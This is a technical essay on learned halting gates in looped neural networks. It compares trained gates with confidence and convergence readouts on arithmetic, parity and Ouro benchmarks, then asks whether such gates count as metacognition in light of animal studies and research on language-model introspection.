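The network stops when the count reaches a chosen number, called the patience. Zhou and colleagues tested the rule on ALBERT, a language model that shares weights between its layers and so resembles a looped model. They attached a classifier to every layer. On a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the full network was right 84.6% of the time. With a patience of six, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 81.7% for a rule based on entropy and 81.5% for one based on top-1 probability. The patience rule used more layers than the other two in this comparison, but Zhou and colleagues report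 that it was also more accurate at equal speed.

"BERT Loses Patience" gives two reasons for distrusting confidence at a single layer. One layer's classifier can be overconfident, whereas several are less likely to agree on a wrong answer. Confidence can also keep rising after accuracy has peaked, which the paper calls overthinking. In a test of ALBERT on recognising paraphrases, the entropy of its predictions kept falling after the tenth layer while its error rate rose.

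The next table applies these measures to an invented question with three possible answers, A, B and C.

| Step | Probabilities of A, B, C | Top-1 probability | Margin | Entropy | KL from previous step | Agreement count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.08 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.227 | 2 |
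| 4 | 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.001 | 3 |

A rule that requires a top-1 probability of 0.85 stops at step 3. One that requires a divergence below 0.01 stops at step 4, because it takes another step to confirm that the prediction has settled. The agreement rule with a patience of one stops at step 2, while the top-1 probability is still below 0.85.

When a model predicts a fair coin flip, a rule that stops once the probabilities settle will stop at step 2, while a rule that requires a probability of 0.85 will run to the last step. Convergence readouts act like estimates of how much continuing would help, and confidence readouts act like estimates of whether the answer is right. Even if a gate only repeats what the trajectory shows, we still need to ask whether it repeats convergence or confidence.

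### Using certainty during training

A readout normally has no effect on the network. An exception is the Continuous Thought Machine, which Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, trained partly according to its own certainty. The network runs for up to 50 steps, or ticks, on a single image and makes a prediction at each one. Its certainty is one minus the entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible for $K$ classes:

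$$\text{certainty}_t = 1 - \frac{H_t}{\ln K}$$

For each image, the training loss is the average of the lowest loss at any tick and the loss at the tick where the network is most certain. If the network is wrong at the tick where it is most certain, the loss from that mistake gets half the weight in the average.

Darlow and colleagues suggest that users could stop the network once its certainty passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, most images reach it in fewer than ten ticks, but about a fifth never do. At 0.5, every image reaches it in fewer than 20 ticks. They also found that, after about 15 ticks, the prediction from the most certain tick so far is better to use than the latest one.

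*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), a later study of the image classifier, notes that the network has no halting mechanism. It always runs all its ticks and takes its answer from the most certain one, so certainty selects the answer but saves no computation. Certainty also helps determine which ticks receive training, so it shapes the trajectory as a learned gate does.

### Separating the gate from the trajectory

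A jointly trained gate decides when the model stops and also weights the training losses. Popescu and colleagues set out to separate these two roles. If the model performs badly, the gate may be stopping it at poor points, or it may have distributed the training so badly that no good stopping points exist.

The main test uses modular arithmetic. The model sees an expression with up to ten operations, written with each operator before its operands, and must give the result modulo 23. For instance, "+ * 5 6 7" means 5 × 6 + 7, which is 37, so the answer is 14, the remainder when 37 is divided by 23. The input doesn't state how many operations the expression contains. The model is a four-layer transformer that can run up to six loops.

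For comparison with the gates, they trained models using fixed weights on the loops:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{6} \pi_t\,\ell_t$$

These weights are the same for every expression and do not define a stopping rule. One version weights all six loops equally, and another uses a geometric prior with $\lambda = 0.3$, which gives weights of about 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, with the remaining 0.17 on the last loop. After training, Popescu and colleagues apply a readout and choose its threshold on separate data.

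The next table shows the average number of loops needed to reach 95% and 98% accuracy, over three training runs. The gates had an advantage because Popescu and colleagues picked the best regularisation strength for each kind of gate but used the margin throughout for the fixed-weight models.

| Prior | Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Fixed weights | Same depth for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 |
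| Uniform | Fixed weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Uniform | Joint | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Uniform | Joint | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached |
| Geometric | Fixed weights | Same depth for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Geometric | Fixed weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Geometric | Joint | Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| Geometric | Joint | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

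With the geometric prior, the margin needs about half as many loops as the linear gate. But the fixed-weight model, which has no adaptive stopping, reaches 95% in 2.50 loops, compared with 2.80 for the linear gate, and that difference is within the variation between runs. A rule that ignores the input therefore does about as well as the gate, which suggests that the gated models' main problem is the quality of their predictions at each loop.

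The paper's most striking comparison also supports this view. A fixed-weight model with a top-1 confidence rule gets 100.0% of test expressions right in an average of 1.26 loops, while a jointly trained gate gets 75.4% right in 1.59 loops. However, the gated model gets only 76.1% right when it runs all six loops on every expression. The gate therefore lowers accuracy by 0.7 points and saves nearly three-quarters of the loops, so it stops well given the poor predictions available to it. The comparison also uses only one model of each kind, at a single regularisation strength, and other gated models in the table did much better.

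Popescu and colleagues also measured accuracy after every loop, ignoring the stopping rules. The fixed-weight models often had useful answers in the early loops, even for long expressions. The gates had learned to give harder expressions a higher probability of a late exit, but the later predictions weren't always accurate enough to justify the extra loops.

Not every readout worked well on the good trajectory. The KL rule needed 2.32 loops to reach 99.9% accuracy. The rule based on distance between hidden states needed 5.80 loops to reach 99.5% and made the model slower than running all six loops. The confidence rule saved loops but made the model only 1.36 times as fast, because much of this small model's running time is outside the loop.

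### Fitting new gates to frozen models

These results leave open whether gates are also worse at reading a trajectory. To test this, Popescu and colleagues froze trained models and fitted new gates to their hidden states. The new gates determined when the model stopped but couldn't change any of its predictions. Some had a single linear layer and others had two layers. The researchers trained some gates on PonderNet's objective and others on the measured improvement at the next loop, as in the second stage of Ouro's training.

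On the fixed-weight models, the new gates came close to the accuracy of the last loop while running far fewer loops on average, and the simple readouts remained competitive with them. On models originally trained jointly with a gate, the new gates did no better than the old ones, and a two-layer gate didn't solve the problem either. The main fault is therefore in the trajectory, since the same kind of gate succeeds on one set of hidden states and fails on another.

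PonderNet's objective produced better gates than the objective based on measured improvement, whose gates tended to stop later without gaining accuracy. This is mildly surprising because the second objective trains the gate more directly to judge whether another loop is worthwhile. The result also means that the success of the new gates does not show that they had learned to forecast gains.

Joint training does not always damage the trajectory. Popescu and colleagues repeated the comparison on parity, using strings of 1 to 40 bits, and found that the gates matched the accuracy of a top-1 confidence rule but used more computation. With equal weights on all loops, the confidence rule reached 99.6% accuracy in 1.30 loops. A linear gate trained with a uniform prior reached the same accuracy in 1.77 loops, and a two-layer gate reached it in 2.37.

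### Why the trajectory matters for simple rules

Simple readouts also depend on how the model was built and trained. In *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026) applied an entropy rule to small language models that had no gate. When the rule saved 10% of the computation, perplexity rose from 36.2 to 50.2 in a looped model and from 34.8 to 55.4 in a standard model of the same effective depth. At a saving of 20%, perplexity reached 84.3 and 112.6 respectively.

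Lee and colleagues attribute the looped model's advantage to its structure. Every loop ends with the same layers that produce the final output, so the hidden state there is close to a form the output layer can decode. The middle layers of a standard model don't have this role. This mechanism requires no training in when to stop, which favours the deflationary view. But both models lost a lot of quality for a modest saving in computation, and a confidence rule could not make up for weak early predictions. The modular-arithmetic models were trained directly at every loop, which is probably one reason the rule worked much better for them.

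### Twelve comparisons on Ouro

Popescu and colleagues then tested the released Ouro models, in two sizes, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left the models unchanged, so the gate and the readouts worked from the same trajectories. Each cell below shows accuracy in percent and the average number of loops out of four. The simple rule is the best readout for that model and benchmark, chosen using separate questions.

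| Benchmark | 1.4B, gate | 1.4B, simple rule | 2.6B, gate | 2.6B, simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6 at 3.75 | 67.3 at 3.86 | 74.4 at 3.33 | 74.7 at 3.30 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.9 at 2.72 | 83.2 at 2.69 | 87.2 at 3.68 | 87.2 at 3.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8 at 2.65 | 59.5 at 3.12 | 66.6 at 3.38 | 65.8 at 2.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8 at 3.13 | 41.6 at 2.95 | 43.4 at 3.78 | 41.6 at 2.63 |
| HellaSwag | 72.8 at 3.94 | 72.9 at 3.13 | 77.5 at 2.93 | 77.6 at 3.69 |
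| CommonsenseQA | 74.7 at 3.43 | 74.9 at 3.93 | 81.1 at 2.49 | 80.5 at 2.37 |

The simple rule is more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, uses fewer loops in seven, and does both in three. The gate also does better overall in three, counting one where accuracy is equal and the gate uses fewer loops. In the other six, the more accurate method also uses more loops. The averages over all twelve are nearly equal, with the gate at 69.2% accuracy and 3.27 loops and the simple rules at 68.9% and 3.21.

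This is much weaker evidence against gates than the arithmetic results. The simple rules had an advantage, because Popescu and colleagues could choose among several for each benchmark. Many of the accuracy differences are also only a few tenths of a point and come from single runs. On the versions of Ouro trained further for reasoning, a simple rule was best in eight of the twelve cases listed and the gate in four.

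In eight of the twelve comparisons in the table, the best readout measured change in the hidden state rather than confidence, but that signal was the least efficient on modular arithmetic. Ouro's trajectories contain usable stopping signals, but no single readout works best everywhere, so someone without data for choosing one might reasonably prefer the gate.

The choice of thresholds can also affect which method does better. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* compared the gate of the smaller Ouro model with a probe fitted to the frozen model, which predicts whether the current answer will stay the same through every later loop. In one comparison, thresholds were chosen to allow an estimated accuracy loss of up to one point on the development questions. The gate then saved 35.9% of the loops on the test questions and the probe 33.7%. When the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range also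 had to be within one point, the probe saved 23.9% and the gate 18.6%. Each of Popescu and colleagues' twelve comparisons also uses one threshold setting per method, so other settings might have changed which method did better.

### What a tie says about the gate

If an untrained threshold does as well as a trained gate, the gate's performance is no reason to think it has further information about the model's state. A large overlap with ordinary confidence is also unsurprising given the gate's design. Ouro's gate computes one weighted sum of the hidden state, and the output layer computes 49,152 from the same state, one for each token in the vocabulary. A model may therefore stop at sensible times because its hidden state contains useful information about its progress, without the gate having any special faculty of self-assessment.

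Equal averages do not prove that the gate and the readout make the same decisions, though. The two methods could match on accuracy and average depth, the measures Popescu and colleagues compare, while stopping early on different questions. A more direct test would be to group questions by the model's confidence, then check whether the gate's output still predicts, within each group, which answers are right or will improve.

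The probe in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* comes closer to such a test. Its inputs include the top-1 probability, two entropies and the running total from Ouro's own gate, so it could combine the gate's information with ordinary confidence. With the stricter threshold rule, it had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained KL readout. The share of loops it saved was 0.1 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.4 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This fits the view that the gate adds little, but it doesn't establish that the gate adds nothing, because the study didn't test the gate's contribution separately.

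### Replies to the deflationary view

One reply is that a redundant signal can still be an assessment. A second thermometer in a room measures the temperature even if it always agrees with the first. If a gate's output varies with the chance that the answer is right, it carries information about that chance, even if the output probabilities carry the same information.

The term "untrained readout" fits the threshold rule, but it fits the output probabilities less well. The usual prediction loss trains the model to give each answer a probability that matches how often it is right, and the fixed-weight models received this training at every loop. The confidence rule therefore uses a learned estimate, made by the output layer instead of a separate gate. On this reply, the network still assesses its answers, but learned halting is less special, because an ordinary classifier that cannot stop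 early also produces such probabilities.

The frozen-model experiment supports a narrower defence of gates. Gates fitted after the model was trained worked when the trajectory was good, so a small trained layer can learn a useful stopping rule. Jointly trained gates failed on modular arithmetic mostly because of how they were trained, which doesn't count against every halting signal. TRM's halting output, for example, avoids the problem because it does not weight the prediction losses at different steps, although it does affect how long the network trains on each puzzle.

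Zhu and colleagues also dispute that the gate is redundant in Ouro. Their gate slightly outperformed a rule based on hidden-state change on MMLU, and they conclude that training on measured gains captures information that hidden-state change does not. Popescu and colleagues found a similar lead on MMLU with the smaller Ouro model, where the gate was slightly more accurate and used slightly fewer loops. But Zhu and colleagues compared their gate only with the hidden-state rule, so their result does not show that the gate contains information beyond the output probabilities. On the larger model, a top-1 probability rule slightly outperformed the gate on MMLU.

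Signals trained on a measured outcome provide stronger evidence against redundancy. RecurTrace's halting head was more accurate than a margin rule while using less than half as many loops, though its fixed minimum of two loops helped. In the low-precision versions of HRM and TRM, the halting head improved accuracy, while a convergence rule reduced it. A trained signal can therefore do better than a simple readout when the readout measures the wrong thing, such as confidence on a question where more computation won't help, or convergence on a wrong answer.

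## The dispute over whether control of computation counts as metacognition

A halting signal can be accurate and save a lot of computation without being a form of self-assessment. Whether it counts as metacognition depends on how strictly the term is defined. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about that, and their debate has mostly been about monkeys. A monkey that declines a test is a good comparison for an exit gate because neither can explain why it stopped.

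### The object level and the meta level

Nelson and Narens distinguish an object level, which does the remembering or learning, from a meta level, which monitors and controls it. The meta level must also contain a model of the object level, such as a mental simulation, that changes as information arrives. They base this requirement on Conant and Ashby's 1970 argument that a system needs such a model to steer a changing process towards a goal. The object level has no model of the meta level.

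Three simpler arrangements do not meet this standard. A mechanism that sends commands but gets no feedback lacks monitoring, while one that only observes, as a spy does, lacks control. If two department heads tell each other about their departments, neither is on a higher level than the other.

Self-monitoring does not have to be accurate to count as metacognition. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, which an astronomer uses to look at the sky, while a researcher in optics studies the telescope itself, including its distortions. A person may act on a distorted view of her own memory, so a psychologist needs to know that view to explain what she does next.

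Their account of memory search comes closest to learned halting. Someone who can't find an answer keeps looking as long as she feels that she knows it and thinks the search is worth the time. Experiments from 1984 showed that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before giving up. But when people ended the search with a wrong answer, the feeling was unrelated to how long they had taken. In people, then, giving up and settling on an answer seem to depend on different signals, whereas an exit gate uses one number for both.

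### Monkeys that skip hard questions

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe the standard experiment on monkeys. A macaque judges, for example, which of two lines is longer or whether a patch of pixels is dense or sparse. A right answer earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a time-out before the next trial. The monkey can also skip the trial by touching another symbol, which brings neither a reward nor a time-out. Experimenters mix easy and hard trials, and most macaques skip more often as the judgment gets harder.

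People who do the same task behave much like the macaques, and they say they skipped because they felt unsure. Smith, Couchman and colleagues (2009) start from the human case, in which people who know that they don't know put off answering or look for help. J. David Smith and others have concluded that macaques are also aware of their own uncertainty.

Robert Hampton ran a version that tests memory. The monkey sees an image, waits, and then chooses whether to take a test on it. Monkeys decline the test more often after longer waits, when they are more likely to have forgotten the image.

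An animal could skip hard trials for simpler reasons than metacognition. It might have learned that lines of a certain length tend to lead to time-outs, or it might respond to its own hesitation. Hampton drew up rules to exclude such explanations, and Proust (2019) adopts them in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*. The main task must have answers that an experimenter can score, and the animal must get some of them wrong. A separate behaviour must regulate the main one and improve the results, as when the animal declines tests it would have failed. The separate behaviour must not depend on which visible option is more attractive, on cues in the surroundings, or on cues from the animal's own outward behaviour.

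### Carruthers's case for first-order states

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the word. In the broad sense, metacognition covers every executive process, meaning any process that monitors and controls others, as attention does. In the narrow sense, it requires metarepresentation, a mental state about another of one's own mental states. The thought that the left line is longer is first-order because it is about the line, whereas the thought that one is unsure which line is longer is higher-order because it is about one's own uncertainty. A process that controls another without representing it is therefore metacognitive only in the broad sense. Carruthers accepts that monkeys have executive control but denies that the experiments on them show metarepresentation.

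His explanation is that the monkey estimates risk. It imagines pressing the key for "dense" and foresees that this will probably fail, which makes pressing it seem bad and skipping seem better. These states are all about actions and their results. The memory test works the same way, because the monkey can follow the rule of taking the test only when an image of what was on the screen comes to mind. Following this rule requires the monkey to have a memory, but not to think about it.

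Carruthers had earlier proposed a gatekeeping mechanism that delays action when two plans are almost equally strong and makes the animal gather more information. A margin rule does much the same in a looped network. Critics replied that a mechanism that assesses whether first-order processes can produce a right answer fits the definition of metacognition. Both sides could therefore accept the same mechanism and still disagree about whether to call it metacognition.

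People's reports about their own choices don't settle the matter either. Carruthers and Williams point out that humans constantly use mental states to explain behaviour, including their own after the fact. Someone who skipped a trial because she was unsure will correctly say so, but it doesn't follow that she was aware of being unsure when she skipped, or that this awareness made her skip.

The risk account has some experimental support. Capuchin monkeys rarely used the option to skip in the original task, where a guess is right half the time. Some researchers took this to mean that capuchins lack metacognition, while Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins just mind risk less than macaques do. When a later experiment offered six answers instead of two, so that a guess was right less than 20% of the time, capuchins began to skip hard trials.

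Carruthers and Williams put more weight on an experiment by Nicholson and colleagues with autistic and non-autistic adults. Everyone did a skipping task modelled on the monkey experiments and another in which they stated their confidence. If both tasks relied on one monitoring process, people who were good at one should have tended to be good at the other, but the correlation was close to zero in both groups. The autistic adults also did as well as the others at skipping but worse at stating their confidence, as one would expect if stating confidence uses the same abilities as reading other people's minds.

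This result separates skipping from explicit self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that skipping involves some monitoring. Carruthers and Williams grant that people might have two unrelated kinds of metacognition, and claim only that this view currently has little support. Proust holds such a view and has other evidence for it.

### Proust's procedural metacognition

Proust defines metacognition as the set of abilities an individual uses to monitor and control her own cognitive activity. One form is conceptual and relies on beliefs about oneself and the task. The other, which she calls procedural, needs no concept of a mind and works through feelings, such as the feeling of knowing a name or of being unsure about an answer.

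These feelings come from cues about how the processing is going, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind and how many alternatives come with it. Psychologists call ease of processing "fluency". The unconscious cues produce a conscious feeling, which the agent can use to decide whether to go on. Over time, she learns which cues go with success by comparing how confident she was with how well she did. This is reinforcement learning, but it strengthens the link between a cue and being right, rather than between a stimulus and a reward such as food.

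The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry describes how fluency can mislead people who reason hurriedly. They overlook a relevant part of the problem, but their answer seems right because it came easily. Convergence readouts can also make a wrong answer seem right.

If procedural metacognition exists, it should appear in children before they can talk about their own minds. In a study Proust describes, children of three and a half tried to remember which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't. But when they had answered correctly, they looked longer at the faces that stood for high confidence.

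Goupil and Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months. Each infant watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited, and then pointed to a box and searched it. A pocket inside the box kept the toy out of reach, so the infant searched for as long as it was willing to persist. How long infants searched depended on both the length of the wait and whether they had pointed to the right box. Proust argues that if persistence reflected the strength of the infant's memory, it would have depended on the wait alone. But memory strength also varies between trials with the same wait, and a stronger memory would make an infant both more accurate and more persistent.

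The same reply can be made to an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues. Rats judged which smell was stronger in a mixture, then could either wait several seconds for a reward or give up and start a new trial. They sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly for the same mixture, and their willingness to wait differed between the two. The activity of about a fifth of the neurons recorded in one region of the frontal cortex predicted whether the choice was right. These results can't be explained only by past rewards for that mixture, but the rats may have smelled it more clearly on some trials than on others, and this first-order difference could have affected both the choice and the waiting.

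Carruthers also objects that Proust's definition is too broad. The brain predicts and corrects the body's movements, and weighs sight against touch according to how reliable each is at the moment. If all such monitoring counts as metacognition, the term is no longer interesting. Proust replies that automatic monitoring does not count, because metacognition belongs to the whole individual, serves a cognitive goal such as remembering, and works through conscious feelings that the agent may use or disregard. The agent has no such choice when the brain weighs sight against touch.

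### One process or two

Mathematical models make part of this dispute more precise by showing what a single stream of evidence can explain and what would require a separate process to assess that stream.

In evidence-accumulation models, one process produces the choice, its timing and the confidence in it. Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen tested this idea in 2009 with monkeys that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The monkeys could sometimes take a smaller but certain reward instead of answering. Neurons that tracked the evidence for one direction or the other had intermediate activity when the monkeys took the certain reward.

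Suppose evidence arrives in small noisy pieces that average $+\mu$ if the dots move up and $-\mu$ if they move down. The brain adds the pieces, answers "up" when the total reaches $A$, and answers "down" when it reaches $-A$. If the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the odds that an answer given at time $t$ is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \frac{\sum_\mu w_\mu\, e^{\mu A - \mu^2 t/2}}{\sum_\mu w_\mu\, e^{-\mu A - \mu^2 t/2}}$$

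where $w_\mu$ is the share of trials with evidence of strength $\mu$. Let half of the trials have strong evidence ($\mu = 1$) and half weak evidence ($\mu = 0.2$), and let $A$ be 1.5. An answer at time 1 is then right 82% of the time, and an answer at time 10 only 65% of the time. The total is 1.5 in both cases, but a slow decision is a sign that the evidence was weak. To be well calibrated, the animal only has to combine the total with the elapsed time. No part of the model examines another part.

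Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw's second-order model (2017) treats confidence as an inference about a separate decision process. Let $d$ be the true direction, +1 or −1. The decision process receives a noisy signal $x_{\text{act}}$ centred on $d$ and chooses the action $a$ according to its sign. The confidence process has its own noisy signal, $x_{\text{conf}}$. It has access to the action but not to $x_{\text{act}}$, and it applies Bayes' rule:

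$$P(d \mid x_{\text{conf}}, a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid d, x_{\text{conf}})\; P(x_{\text{conf}} \mid d)\; P(d)$$

Confidence is the probability assigned to the direction the animal chose. The factor $P(a \mid d, x_{\text{conf}})$ describes how reliable the decision process is, so the confidence process contains a small model of the decision process, much as Nelson and Narens require of a meta level.

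Suppose both signals have a variance of 1 and unrelated noise, so that the decision process is right 84% of the time. A choice of "up" alone then favours "up" by 5.3 to 1. If $x_{\text{conf}}$ is −1, it favours "down" by 7.4 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 0.72 to 1 for "up", so the animal has 42% confidence in the answer it has just given.

If choice and confidence rely on the same signal and there are two possible answers, confidence at the moment of choice can't fall below 50%, because evidence favouring the other answer would have led to that answer instead. People do sometimes realise that they have just pressed the wrong key, but a first-order process could also come to favour the other answer if it kept accumulating evidence after the choice. The second-order model makes a more distinctive prediction: acting can itself change confidence, because the action carries information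 about a signal that the confidence process cannot access.

### A threshold that falls with time

People working on a problem also have to decide when to stop. The simplest rule is to continue until confidence reaches a fixed threshold. In Rakefet Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, the threshold falls over time, so a person accepts an answer after five minutes that she would have rejected after one. Nelson and Narens had already sketched a version of this for memory. In their version, someone who finds an unconvincing answer, keeps searching and finds nothing better may lower her threshold and give the first answer.

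Suppose a person stops working on a problem when her confidence in her answer reaches a threshold, which is 90% after one minute and drops by ten points a minute. On an easy problem, her confidence is 60% after one minute and 85% after two, so she stops at two minutes. On a hard problem, her confidence rises from 40% to 50%, 58% and 64%, so she stops at four minutes with much less confidence. With a fixed threshold of 80%, she would still be working on the hard problem.

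Longer work therefore ends in lower confidence. The accumulation model with the fixed limit $A$ makes the same prediction without a falling threshold, so this pattern alone does not show that people relax their standards. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to ask people how confident they are while they are still working.

Ouro's stopping rule has a falling threshold built into its arithmetic. If the running total of exit probabilities was $S_{t-1}$ after the previous step, it reaches the threshold $q$ at step $t$ when

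$$\lambda_t \;\ge\; \frac{q - S_{t-1}}{1 - S_{t-1}}$$

The gate output needed to stop falls as the cumulative halting probability grows. With $q = 0.9$ and a gate that outputs 0.6 at every step, the output needed is 0.90 at step 1, 0.75 at step 2 and 0.375 at step 3, so the model stops at step 3 even though the gate's output never changes. The required output falls only because the probabilities add up, but an observer might conclude that the model had become less demanding as it spent more time.

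### What recent writers require of language models

Researchers who study language models use these words even more loosely. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of metacognition in the field. Some use the term for a model's revision of its own output, while others use it for an assessment of competence based on internal representations.

Work on adaptive computation sometimes uses "introspection" to mean only the allocation of computation. In *Mind over Body*, Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2025) attach a second network, which they call an introspection network, to a prediction network. It takes the prediction network's activations as input and selects which layers should repeat their computation until the result settles. Training penalizes both wrong predictions and the amount of computation used. On a version of the moving-dots task, the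 system used more layers for harder images. The introspection network controls computation, which is metacognition in the executive sense, but it produces no statement about itself.

Writers who reserve the word "metacognition" for self-reports require more than control of computation. Comsa and Shanahan require that the internal state help cause an accurate report of it. A model that always reports 80% confidence fails this condition, even on questions where 80% is the right figure.

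The requirement of a causal link is fairly easy to satisfy, and an outside observer might know just as much as the model. Song and colleagues therefore ask for privileged access. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), this means a self-report must be more reliable than anything a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection as computing a function of one's own policy, the probabilities that govern a model's outputs. They asked models to predict, for example, a certain word of their own reply without first writing the reply, or the choice they would make after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. Other models were asked to make the same predictions. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

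On this definition, some halting signals would come close to introspection. CALM's trained classifier predicts whether the current layer's top token will match the last layer's. Whether they match depends only on the model and its input, so the classifier estimates a function of the model's own processing. Naphade and colleagues call this mechanistic introspection when the function also involves the model's parameters or activations. The correctness of an answer is a different kind of target because it also depends on the world.

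Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not enough, and that many experiments don't establish it. In one of the studies they re-examined, experimenters sorted sentences into two groups by the model's hidden states, showed the model examples with their group labels, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, but simple classifiers that received only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them, did at least as well, so the result didn't show that the model had access to its own hidden states. When Singh and colleagues defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always naming the larger group.

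Another study asked models how they would resolve a conflict between what they had learned in training and information in the prompt. The labels again came from hidden states. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, while the model itself reached 48%.

Singh and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected a fair share of the injections and raised few false alarms. But both models also often reported an injected thought in added trials where the researchers injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. When the models could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation, neither could reliably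 tell the two manipulations apart. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual, rather than that someone had altered their internal state.

Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, in which one internal representation is about another. They compare this to reflection in programming. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its hidden states, but nobody calls that introspection. Their other example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule could be highly accurate and has direct access to the activations, but it only compares a number with a threshold.

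Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this notion is demanding. Other philosophical accounts hold that people know their own minds by inference, as they know other people's, or that they find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. Language models could satisfy these accounts more easily. The experiments show that the usual tests can't establish introspection in models, but they don't show that models lack it.

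### Which requirements an exit gate meets

| Requirement | Exit gate |
|---|---|
| Receives information about a process and can end it | Met, if the code skips the remaining steps |
| Contains a changing model of that process | Partly met at best |
| Improves results through its decisions | Met in some models |
| Uses information that an outside observer lacks | Untested for Ouro |
| Works through conscious feelings that the agent can disregard | Not met |
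| Draws on evidence partly separate from the evidence for the answer | Untested |
| Contributes to an accurate report | Not met, because the gate makes no report |
| Is about another internal state | Untested |

An exit gate has the two-way flow that Nelson and Narens describe if its output ends the loop. Ouro's released code runs every loop regardless of the gate's output, so the gate there has no control over the amount of computation.

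It is less clear that a gate contains a model of the process it controls. Its weights are fixed after training, and in Ouro's stopping rule only the hidden state it reads and the running total change from step to step. A gate that has learned to predict the gain from another loop does contain a very simple model of the loop, but a jointly trained gate may not have learned to make that prediction.

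Predictions got worse in Wu and colleagues' shuffling experiment, which shows that a gate can meet Hampton's requirement that the second behaviour should help. His ban on external cues is harder to satisfy, because a gate on the parity task could stop according to the number of non-zero elements, which an observer could also count from the input.

The control that Singh and colleagues used would test this directly. One would train a classifier on the input embeddings alone and see whether it can predict Ouro's gate output, or predict the gain from another loop as well as the gate does. The Tiny Recursive Model's halting head passes a related test, since its score differs between attempts at the same puzzle. For Ouro, the result would also depend on what information the outside observer is allowed to use. Popescu and colleagues found that gates and simple readouts perform almost equally well,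 which suggests that the gate has little or no advantage over an observer with access to the model's output probabilities.

Proust attributes metacognition to animals more readily than Carruthers does, but her theory excludes the gate just as firmly. Once the running total reaches the threshold, the loop ends, and no other part of the network can take the signal into account and still continue. By her standard, this is automatic monitoring, like weighing sight against touch. There is also no evidence that a gate's output involves any feeling.

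It is still unclear whether Ouro's gate passes the mathematical test. The gate shares a hidden state with the output layer, which looks like the first-order arrangement, but the gate's own weights could pick up evidence that doesn't affect the answer. Comparing answers given with equal confidence, already suggested as a way to test whether the gate is redundant, would also help to settle this.

Carruthers's risk account fits the Hierarchical Reasoning Model almost exactly. The network chooses between halting and continuing by comparing their expected rewards, which is how he thinks a macaque decides whether to skip a trial. Someone who counts this as metacognition could reply that the reward depends on whether the network's own answer is right, so the halt value is about that answer. That follows only if training a signal on a label is enough to make the signal about whatever the label describes.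 Singh and colleagues reject a similar inference because one state can vary with another without being about it.

The design of Ouro's gate also counts against calling it metacognition, because comparing a weighted sum with a threshold is very close to Singh and colleagues' example of the rule that prints a message. Any second-order representation would have to lie in the hidden state, where the gate could read it. A researcher could test for one by finding a part of the state that tracks how reliable the current answer is, changing it, and checking whether the model stops at a different step but gives the same answer. Singh and colleagues regard this separation as the practical sign of second-order computation, though not as its definition.

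## Evidence on whether stopping time follows difficulty

A network's halting signal can't be estimating difficulty if the network takes the same number of steps on easy and hard inputs. Stopping time rises with difficulty on mazes, long sums and graph problems, but it mostly doesn't in looped language models that answer mathematics questions in ordinary text.

### Longer paths and larger mazes

Graves found longer stopping times on larger parity problems, as did Banino and colleagues. Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) extended the test to images in *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*. Their networks apply the same image-processing layers repeatedly, and an ACT halting unit determines when to stop.

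In the PathFinder task, each image contains two dots, some distractors and two long curves made of short segments. The network has to judge whether the dots mark the two ends of the same curve. The training images had curves of 9, 14 or 18 segments, and the networks typically stopped after four to six steps on the 9-segment curves. On curves of 21 and 24 segments, longer than any in training, the best network took nine steps on most images. Its accuracy was 93% at 21 segments and 86% at 24, compared with 50% for guessing.

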